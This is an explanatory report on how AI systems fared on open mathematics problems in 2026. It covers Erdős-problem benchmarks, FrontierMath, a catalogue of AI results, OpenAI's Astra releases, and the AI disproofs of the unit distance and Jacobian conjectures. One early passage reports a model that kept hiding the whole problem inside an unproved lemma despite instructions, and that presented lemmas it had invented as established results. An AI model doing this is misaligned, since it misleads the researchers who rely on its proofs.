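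Problem 125 concerns the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, however large *N* is. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they don't, using places where a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. It had first answered the question for a different definition of density, or share. The researchers then noticed the ambiguity and corrected the statement, and the system solved the corrected version too.

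Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but this excludes the 344 failures, and they acknowledge that identifying the tractable problems was a significant expense. They also reran the nine solved statements with simpler systems. A basic version with only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean solved all nine, though the full version was two to five times cheaper on two of them. Versions with smaller Gemini models solved none, so the strength of the language model seems to matter more than the rest of the system. *h1* (2026), which describes a newer theorem-proving system, reports that the system solved five of the six statements it was tested on from the same nine. Because all six had already been solved, the results can be used to compare costs but not success rates.

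Many of the best partial proofs failed because they depended entirely on one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. The model kept doing this even when told not to. Other partial proofs relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as established results.

The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The rate is probably higher because the problems are easier. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses the same 492 conjectures to compare language models, describes most of them as having received little attention.

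### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems began as a small pilot early in 2026. It contains research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and each answer would be an object that a computer can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, form the editorial board. The problems are sorted into four tiers of significance. When the list had 15 problems, four were classed as "moderately interesting", five as "solid result", three as "major advance" and three as "breakthrough", according to *Moderately Interesting*, a blog post about the first AI solution. Even for the lowest tier, Epoch AI looks for problems that are at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on.

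By the end of July 2026 the list had grown to 50 problems. In August Epoch provisionally marked one as solved by AI. The problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic had credited the solution to three people and Claude. A day before marking that problem, Epoch had marked another, about a large symmetry group called M23, as solved by humans, because the team that solved it could not separate its own reasoning from the AI system's. In September Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and applied it to several problems.

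These entries don't give a success rate, because anyone can try the problems with any budget and Epoch stopped displaying failed attempts in June. Epoch also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the kind its checking programs could accept. By that estimate, even a perfect system would solve only 60–90% of them.

Epoch AI has also removed some problems from the list after AI solved them. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had used AI to solve a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. Epoch removed the problem in July, judging in hindsight that it was not notable enough. In March it had removed another problem that AI had solved, after deciding that no solution would be publishable. Both decisions may be right, but people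 easily underrate a problem once they have seen the answer.

### FrontierMath Erdős

For a second collection, Epoch asked Bloom to choose the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems that remained open in August 2026. He included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He chose 68 conjectures, from 65 numbered problems, and estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

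In *FrontierMath Erdős*, each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had computer algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human help. To succeed, it had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program, designed to withstand deliberate cheating, checked that the model had proved exactly the given statement without extra axioms.

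A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (2.9%). It proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247, and disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, for $218. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch estimates that the expected cost of a solution is roughly $10,000, at $300 an attempt.

Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts the model solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved:

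| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers, none larger than *N*, in which no two different selections have the same total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property and give *N* = 2^(*n*−1). Erdős conjectured that *N* can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best construction people had found reached about 0.22 × 2^*n*. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that *N* can be below any fixed fraction of 2^*n*, however small, if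 *n* is large enough. This success does not count towards the 2.9% because it cost more than $300.

Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at these five problems. None of the 172 completed attempts at another 56 conjectures succeeded. The outcome therefore depended much more on the problem than on luck, and a second or third attempt at this scale did not help for most of the list.

Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. A model with a $300 budget could find a correct argument but spend the whole budget before finishing the formal proof.

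By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the *FrontierMath Erdős* results page, many of them through OpenAI's mass release of proofs that month. At the Kourovka notebook's rate of about 2.3% a year, one would expect about 0.4 solutions in three months. The difference is strong evidence that AI has sped up work on difficult Erdős problems, but 17 out of 68 is not a benchmark score, because the solvers had no common budget and the tally includes solutions that people found without AI.

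### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI on research questions that mathematicians contribute from their own work. They have already solved each question with a short proof that they have not published or posted online, so its difficulty is roughly known and no model could have seen the answer in training.

*FrontierMath Erdős* reports that in the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, with two or three referees assigned to each. They judged novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions as a journal would. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

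That 70% combines the results of four systems, and any one of them may have done worse. It is still far higher than the 3% on Bloom's list. Current methods can reach a question that a specialist has recently answered with a short proof. First Proof is good evidence that AI can do a substantial part of everyday research mathematics, but people had not spent decades trying to answer its questions.

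### Comparing the rates

| Trial | List | Limit | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | One week for the whole list | 4 new, in whole or part | 0.6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 formal Erdős statements | 3,000 episodes each | 9 | 2.5% |
| *FrontierMath Erdős*, benchmark run | 68 selected conjectures | $300 and 72 hours each | 2 | 2.9% |
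| *FrontierMath Erdős*, all attempts | The same 68 | Varied | 5 | 7.4% |
| First Proof, second round | 10 questions with secret answers | Four systems | 7 | 70% |

Each round of attempts removes the problems that AI finds easiest, so later lists contain a larger share of difficult ones. Bloom then chose the hardest-looking problems from those that were left. The 2.5% and 2.9% therefore don't show that AI hardly improved between May and September 2026. Makers of other collections also have to remove problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems from many fields, moved four problems out of its open set because someone had resolved them in 2026, and dropped another because the answer was already in the literature.

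The same problem can appear on two lists with different claims to prove. Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden number *W*(*k*), the smallest *N* for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to *N* in two colours contains *k* equally spaced numbers of the same colour. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the gap between *W*(*k*) and *W*(*k* + 1) grows without limit, which counts as one of its nine successes. For his list, Bloom chose the claim that *W*(*k*) grows faster than any exponential, which Astra did not settle in any of Epoch's attempts.

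The budgets can't be compared either, because one is measured in episodes (3,000) and the other in dollars. The numbers of successes are also small, so the true success rates are uncertain. With 2 solutions in 68 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 10%. With 9 in 353, it could be between about 1% and 5%.

The cleanest comparison comes from Epoch, which ran five models on the same conjectures with the same budget. Only the newest model, Astra, solved any of them. A difference of two solutions is weak evidence of progress, but Astra solved problems 74 and 126 repeatedly, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

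### From typical problems to famous ones

The trials are fairly good evidence that an inexpensive run on a typical problem from a list of open problems will probably fail, and that any solution is likely to apply known methods to a question few people had worked on. Feng and colleagues thought the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions Aletheia solved, except perhaps 1051. By September this was not true of Astra's solutions, because Bloom had picked problems that had mostly received a lot of attention over several decades.

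The rates are a much weaker guide to whether a system can solve any particular famous problem. A 3% success rate on a list doesn't mean the system has a 3% chance on each problem. Astra solved two of Bloom's conjectures every time it tried and failed every time on most of the others. The lists also favour certain kinds of mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes were concentrated in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed and proofs often split into manageable parts. They thought their system could not solve problems that need extensive new theory. Bloom's list includes several conjectures famous within those two areas, but none of the Millennium Prize Problems.

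Developers can also spend far more on one famous problem than anyone spends on a benchmark problem. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations cost an estimated $10 million, as much as about 33,000 of Epoch's $300 attempts. No published trial has spent close to that much on each problem in a fixed list.

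## Catalogues and mass releases of AI-solved problems

The biggest AI results appear in public catalogues and company releases, which rarely record failures, rather than in trials on fixed lists of problems. A catalogue of 510 solved problems could come from 1,000 attempts or 100,000, so the success rate could be 51% or 0.5%. A catalogue can still show that AI can solve a certain kind of problem, since one well-checked case is enough. Epoch AI describes the best results of 2026 as an "existence proof" in this sense.

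### The VibeMathed catalogue

VibeMathed is a public catalogue of AI results in mathematics. Its editors add the best-known results by hand and import solved Erdős problems from Tao's wiki, taking only full solutions and checking each one against Bloom's site. Readers can also submit entries, which the editors review before publishing. Every entry must cite a primary source that others can check. The catalogue accepts autonomous, co-developed and assisted results, but not papers for which AI only wrote text, drew figures or ran routine code checks.

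Each problem gets a significance score from 0 to 100 for how much mathematicians cared about it before anyone solved it. Decades of documented attempts raise the score, as does a place on a well-known list or importance to other mathematics. Age or difficulty alone does not. An automated scoring prompt places each problem relative to others whose scores the editors have fixed or described:

| Score | Reference problem |
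|---|---|
| 100 | Riemann hypothesis |
| 85–90 | Goldbach conjecture, twin prime conjecture, Navier–Stokes problem |
| About 80 | Collatz conjecture |
| 65 | Jacobian conjecture |
| 55 | Cycle double cover conjecture |
| 45 | Connes's rigidity conjecture |
| 40 | Unit distance conjecture |
| 10 | A typical numbered Erdős problem |
| 5 | A typical conjecture generated by a computer program |

These scores are rough judgements, and hindsight could distort them even though the instructions say to ignore the solution. They still show roughly how quickly the highest score among AI-solved problems rose. That score was 37 on 11 May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro solved a question of Michel Talagrand's. It rose to 40 later that month with the unit distance conjecture, to 55 on 10 July with the cycle double cover conjecture and to 65 on 20 July with the Jacobian conjecture. On the same scale, the results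 announced on the Navier–Stokes equations in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November would score 85–90 and 100 respectively.

The cycle double cover conjecture is about networks of points joined by edges. It says that if removing any one edge never cuts a network into more pieces, then you can choose a collection of closed loops so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces. The same idea works for any network that meets the condition and can be drawn on flat paper without crossings. Other networks have no ready-made faces, and the general question had been open since the 1970s.

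The proof came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells access to, so in July a system available outside the laboratories could solve a problem of this standing. Bespoke Labs' blog post *conjecturebench 15k open math problems for you to solve* reported that the proof had since been independently verified but did not name the people who checked it.

### Did older problems resist more?

Readers can also use VibeMathed's data to compare a problem's significance with its age when AI solved it. The unit distance conjecture was 80 years old, the cycle double cover conjecture about 50 and the Jacobian conjecture 87. AI systems solved them in that order, so they did not progress steadily from younger problems to older ones, but three cases are too few to support any further conclusion.

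Even the full catalogue couldn't settle the question, because that would also require the ages of the problems AI systems failed to solve. Suppose AI solved 20% of the recent problems people gave it and only 5% of the old ones. If people gave it ten times as many old problems as recent ones, most of the solved problems would still be old. Significance and age are also partly linked by design, since decades of documented attempts raise a problem's significance score.

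### Growth and unchecked entries

The catalogue had 14 entries for the period to the end of 2025, 66 by the end of March 2026, 258 by the middle of the year and 510 on 9 August. That is about two new entries a day in the second quarter and about six a day from July to early August.

The growth may look steeper than it was, because the site seems to have gone online only in July 2026 and its editors may have missed many earlier results when they searched for them. But for that to explain the whole increase since the second quarter, they would have to have missed about two thirds of that quarter's results. Other evidence suggests that much of the growth is real. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of that rise may come from authors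 becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

A more serious objection concerns how many entries anyone independent has checked. VibeMathed assigns each entry one of six levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Lean-verified | Lean accepts the whole proof, and the formal statement has independent confirmation |
| Independently expert-verified | Named specialists with no stake in the claim endorse the proof |
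| Site-confirmed | The main tracker for the problem accepts the claim, or VibeMathed reproduces the result |
| Lean-checked, statement unaudited | Lean accepts the proof, but nobody independent has compared the statement with the problem |
| Unreviewed | Nobody independent has checked the mathematics |
| Contested | Someone disputes the claim, or its authors have withdrawn it |

A reader's chart from 6 August showed a rapidly growing gap between the number of entries and the number independently verified. Authors usually supply a Lean proof themselves, but without an independent reader, it is uncertain whether the formal statement matches the original problem. The figure of 510 therefore counts claims, many of them probably correct. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that Tao had warned that summer of a shift from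 a scarcity of proofs to "proof overload".

### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, the model it began releasing in September. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model generated the mathematical arguments, people used it to write them up, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. Anthropic's Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable 5 and reported solutions to five within a day.

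| Problem | Astra's result | Fable within a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A tighter limit on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space | |
| Binary and spherical codes | Much tighter limits on the size of codes whose words must differ by a set amount | |
| Non-sofic groups | A group that simpler groups can't approximate in a particular way | |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Disproved | Yes |
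| Arithmetic circuits | A higher minimum for the number of steps needed to compute the permanent, a function of a grid of numbers | Yes |
| Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially | Yes |
| Closest vector problem | Even quite rough approximate answers are hard to compute | Yes |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior grid point | Yes |
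| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | Erdős problem 183 | |
| Extremal numbers | Erdős problems 146 and 180 | |

Problem 183 is the easiest to state. If every pair among six points is joined by a red or blue line, there must be a triangle of a single colour. Six is the smallest number of points that guarantees this with two colours, and 17 is the smallest with three. The problem asks how quickly this minimum grows as colours are added, and Astra proved that it grows faster than any exponential.

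A Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026) said that all ten problems had been open for at least ten years, and most for far longer. The general limit on sphere packing had stood since 1978. Quanta Magazine (2026) quoted Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

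OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the cost per problem, but also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without getting a solution. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium problem, though it hadn't spent much on each. The $200 is the cost of a solution when someone already knows which problems the model can solve. Epoch counted failures in its trial on 68 Erdős conjectures and put the expected cost at about $10,000.

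OpenAI also understated how much progress people had made. It first said that the main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, but later changed its wording. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called this research misconduct. The main step in the proof about non-sofic groups combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers co-written by Andreas Thom, who described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary". Unlike Erdős problem 333, neither problem had already been solved, but people had supplied important parts of both solutions quite recently.

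Henry Yuen's account of the quantum result is good evidence of its difficulty. Yuen spent a couple of years on the problem as a graduate student and in 2016 proved a weaker version, in which the chance of winning falls more slowly. About a month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the full question, and it made little progress. Astra's proof builds on his paper, adding techniques that he thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably collectively knew.

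Alpöge said that he had used a generic prompt, no internet access and precautions against leaks. The critic Gary Marcus argued from the outcome that OpenAI should have run a control group. The outcome also suggests that some of these problems had stayed open partly because nobody had tried a released model on them. But five out of ten is not Fable's success rate on open problems, because Alpöge used a list of problems that another AI system had already solved.

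### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a newer internal model, which had also produced its Navier–Stokes result. It grouped them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Neither number is a count of solved problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI claimed solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of problems.

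OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

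OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. If so, the method was far simpler than the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which used thousands of agents. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they could use the model and repeat the results.

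One of the most striking claims concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method needs about *n*³ steps for two *n* × *n* grids, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. The best method people had found needs about *n*<sup>2.37</sup> steps, and OpenAI's manuscript lowers the exponent to 2.25. For very large grids, doubling *n* would then multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster, according to a summary relayed by thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.

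Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where a player assigns values to variables to satisfy as many constraints as possible. According to the conjecture, even distinguishing puzzles in which almost all the constraints can be satisfied from those in which almost none can is as hard as a large class of famously difficult problems. The problem was clearly not neglected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

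### Errors and checks since October

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722 released.

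None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. At the release, 127 of the 372 results had one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The number later rose to roughly 156, or about 42% of the main results. allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics* gives a figure of about 300, probably a count of manuscripts rather than main results.

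The blogger thezvi argues that verification must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake. This is partly right, but many of the papers run to more than 100 pages and few people are qualified to read any given one, so the 2.4% is a minimum. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which were still more than half of the total at the end of November.

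### What mathematicians made of the release

Specialists were often very impressed by the results in their own fields. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a person an immediate Fields Medal. Isaac Kim, who works on quantum information, called the list of solved problems in his area shocking. Michael Douglas of Harvard University thought the release was more important than the Navier–Stokes result and said it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

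Mathematicians were less happy with the papers themselves. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist who sits on the panel that advised OpenAI on the release, said that a problem's importance eventually depends on the new directions it opens and what its proof reveals about other problems. Nobody could judge most of the results by that standard yet.

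The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the whole release, calling the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao shared its statement, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*. These objections are about how companies should do mathematics and aren't evidence that the proofs are wrong.

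### How many attempts succeeded?

The October release comes closer to giving a success rate than most collections, because OpenAI said how many problems it tried. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives 9.3%. Counting only the main results with Lean proofs gives about 4%. Either figure would be remarkable if most of the 4,000 problems resembled the best-known ones in the release, but much less so if most were narrow questions from recent papers.

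The 9.3% is too high as a rate of complete solutions if many families only report progress or if more of the unformalized proofs fail, and too low if OpenAI left out correct solutions that it thought too minor to publish. It is also accurate only if each family answers one of the problems posed. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the model could choose its own questions, it could favour those it was likely to answer, and the rate would be a poor guide to how it would do on problems that people choose.

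The figure of three hours of computing per result probably also excludes failed attempts. If each failed attempt took as long as a successful one, OpenAI used about 32 hours for every family it published. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

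## Famous conjectures that AI systems disproved

In 2026 AI systems disproved several conjectures that had been open for decades. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May, and Levent Alpöge found one to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude in July. In October OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of computer science papers.

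### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid does better, because you can scale it so that one of its most common distances equals one unit. A distance of √65 grid spacings works well, since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and each point far from the edge has 16 others at that distance. At √1105 spacings, each such point has 32.

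Continuing in this way, Erdős got about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs of points one unit apart, where *c* is a constant. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of *n*, but the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, every large enough set of *n* points has fewer than *n*^(1+ε) unit distances.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to OpenAI's announcement by nine mathematicians, describes how much effort had gone into the problem. The best upper bound, about *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the question. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof. In April 2026 Thomas Bloom included it in his top ten Erdős problems, a list meant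 to counter the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial. OpenAI announced the counterexample on 20 May.

The grid works because of how numbers factor. If you treat the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 as (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Each new prime that factors this way doubles the number of points at the chosen distance. But each is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow quickly to fit the distance.

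Other number systems, called number fields, have their own whole numbers and factorisations. Their size is measured by a degree, which is 2 for the system containing *a* + *bi*. People had thought of using number fields, and the natural approach is to fix one and take larger and larger numbers in it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, showed that this gives Erdős's old bound whichever field you choose, but nothing in his calculation would lead someone to try a sequence of fields.

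OpenAI's model kept the size of the numbers fixed and let the degree grow. In a field of degree 2*f*, a single prime such as 101 can split into 2*f* factors, so the number of choices from one prime grows exponentially with *f*. The field's whole numbers form a lattice in a space with *f* complex coordinates, and keeping only one coordinate projects the lattice onto the plane. Two lattice points that differ by a number of size 1 in every coordinate are exactly one unit apart in the plane.

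Suppose each of the *n* = *B*^*f* points has about *A*^*f* others at distance one. That is about *n*^(log *A*/log *B*) neighbours per point, a fixed power of *n*, which contradicts the conjecture if *A* is greater than 1. In most sequences of fields, the lattice thins out too fast for points to have that many neighbours. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build sequences in which it doesn't, and the model used their method.

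People contributed little to the original argument. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) writes that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The result is therefore autonomous by the definition used here. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, soon convinced himself that it was correct.

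The nine mathematicians also shortened the proof. The model had used many primes at once, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. The simplified version gives at least *n*^(1+ε) unit distances, with ε about 6 × 10^−38. At that exponent, the guaranteed number of pairs doesn't reach 2*n* until *n* has about 5 × 10^36 digits. Sawin's separate paper, also from May, gave an explicit exponent by a related method. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites further work on the exponent from the next two weeks, including a public discussion that began the day after the announcement. The true exponent is still unknown and could be anywhere from just above 1 to 4/3.

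Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom and three others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture is that adding and multiplying the members of a set in pairs must produce either a great many different sums or a great many different products. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the version for whole numbers remains open. Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two problems more closely related to the unit distance problem, including its three-dimensional form.

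Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist and one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. He thought no earlier AI proof came close to that standard. Bloom was more reserved about what the paper taught geometers, noting that it brought no powerful new geometric tools, whereas proving the conjecture would probably have required them.

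### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and produces another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Some maps are easy to undo. If a map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²), subtracting *x*² from the second number recovers the original pair. Others lose information. Squaring, for example, sends both 2 and −2 to 4.

The Jacobian determinant, which you calculate from a map's derivatives, describes how the map stretches space around each point. Wherever it isn't zero, you can undo the map within a small enough region. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked about polynomial maps whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture says that another polynomial map can always undo such a map completely. The one-variable case is easy to prove because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

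The general question absorbed a lot of work. In 1982 Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that it was enough to settle the conjecture for maps of degree three, provided one did so in every dimension. Arno van den Essen published a whole book on the subject in 2000. Then, on 19 July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full:

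- *f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- *f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Checking it takes two steps. One is to work out the nine partial derivatives and combine them into the determinant. Every term containing a variable cancels, which leaves −2. Algebra software does this almost instantly, and a patient person can do it on paper. The other step is to put in three different points and see that they give the same output:

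| Input (*x*, *y*, *z*) | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

All three inputs produce the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so this map has no inverse of any kind.

The calculation is so short that checking it is hardly a problem. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that a Lean check already existed when Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning. It is less clear how much of the work was human. Alpöge, himself an expert in computational mathematics, credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem. Whether the result is autonomous or co-developed depends on how much Alpöge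 directed Claude's search, which can't be determined from the formula.

Mathew complained to Roytburg that one could check the result but not tell a story about it. A partial explanation followed within days. Gao dates an infinite family of counterexamples by Gallagher to 20 July and a geometric explanation by Speyer to 23 July (*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, 2026). Speyer found that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. A point outside a circle lies on two of the circle's tangents, and a point can lie on three or more tangents of a more complicated curve. This is roughly why several inputs can share an output.

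Gao extended the idea to every dimension above two, with examples in which a typical output comes from as many inputs as you like. Van den Essen's paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives a simpler method. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) cites counterexamples from July to two related conjectures, the Gaussian moments conjecture and the Hessian conjecture. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) still listed the two-variable case of the Jacobian Conjecture as open in November.

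### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition names up to three variables and requires at least one of them to have the value given for it, as in "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* assignments to try. Researchers had found faster methods, but in the worst case their running times still grew like 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c*.

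In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this kind of growth was unavoidable: for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(ε*n*) time. Computer scientists then used this conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), to argue that other problems have no fast algorithms either. If a fast method for scheduling, say, would give a fast method for 3-SAT, then ETH implies that no fast scheduling method exists.

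OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that an internal model had found an algorithm that breaks this limit, and Anthropic published a different one within days. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both count the satisfying assignments in

2^*O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) time.

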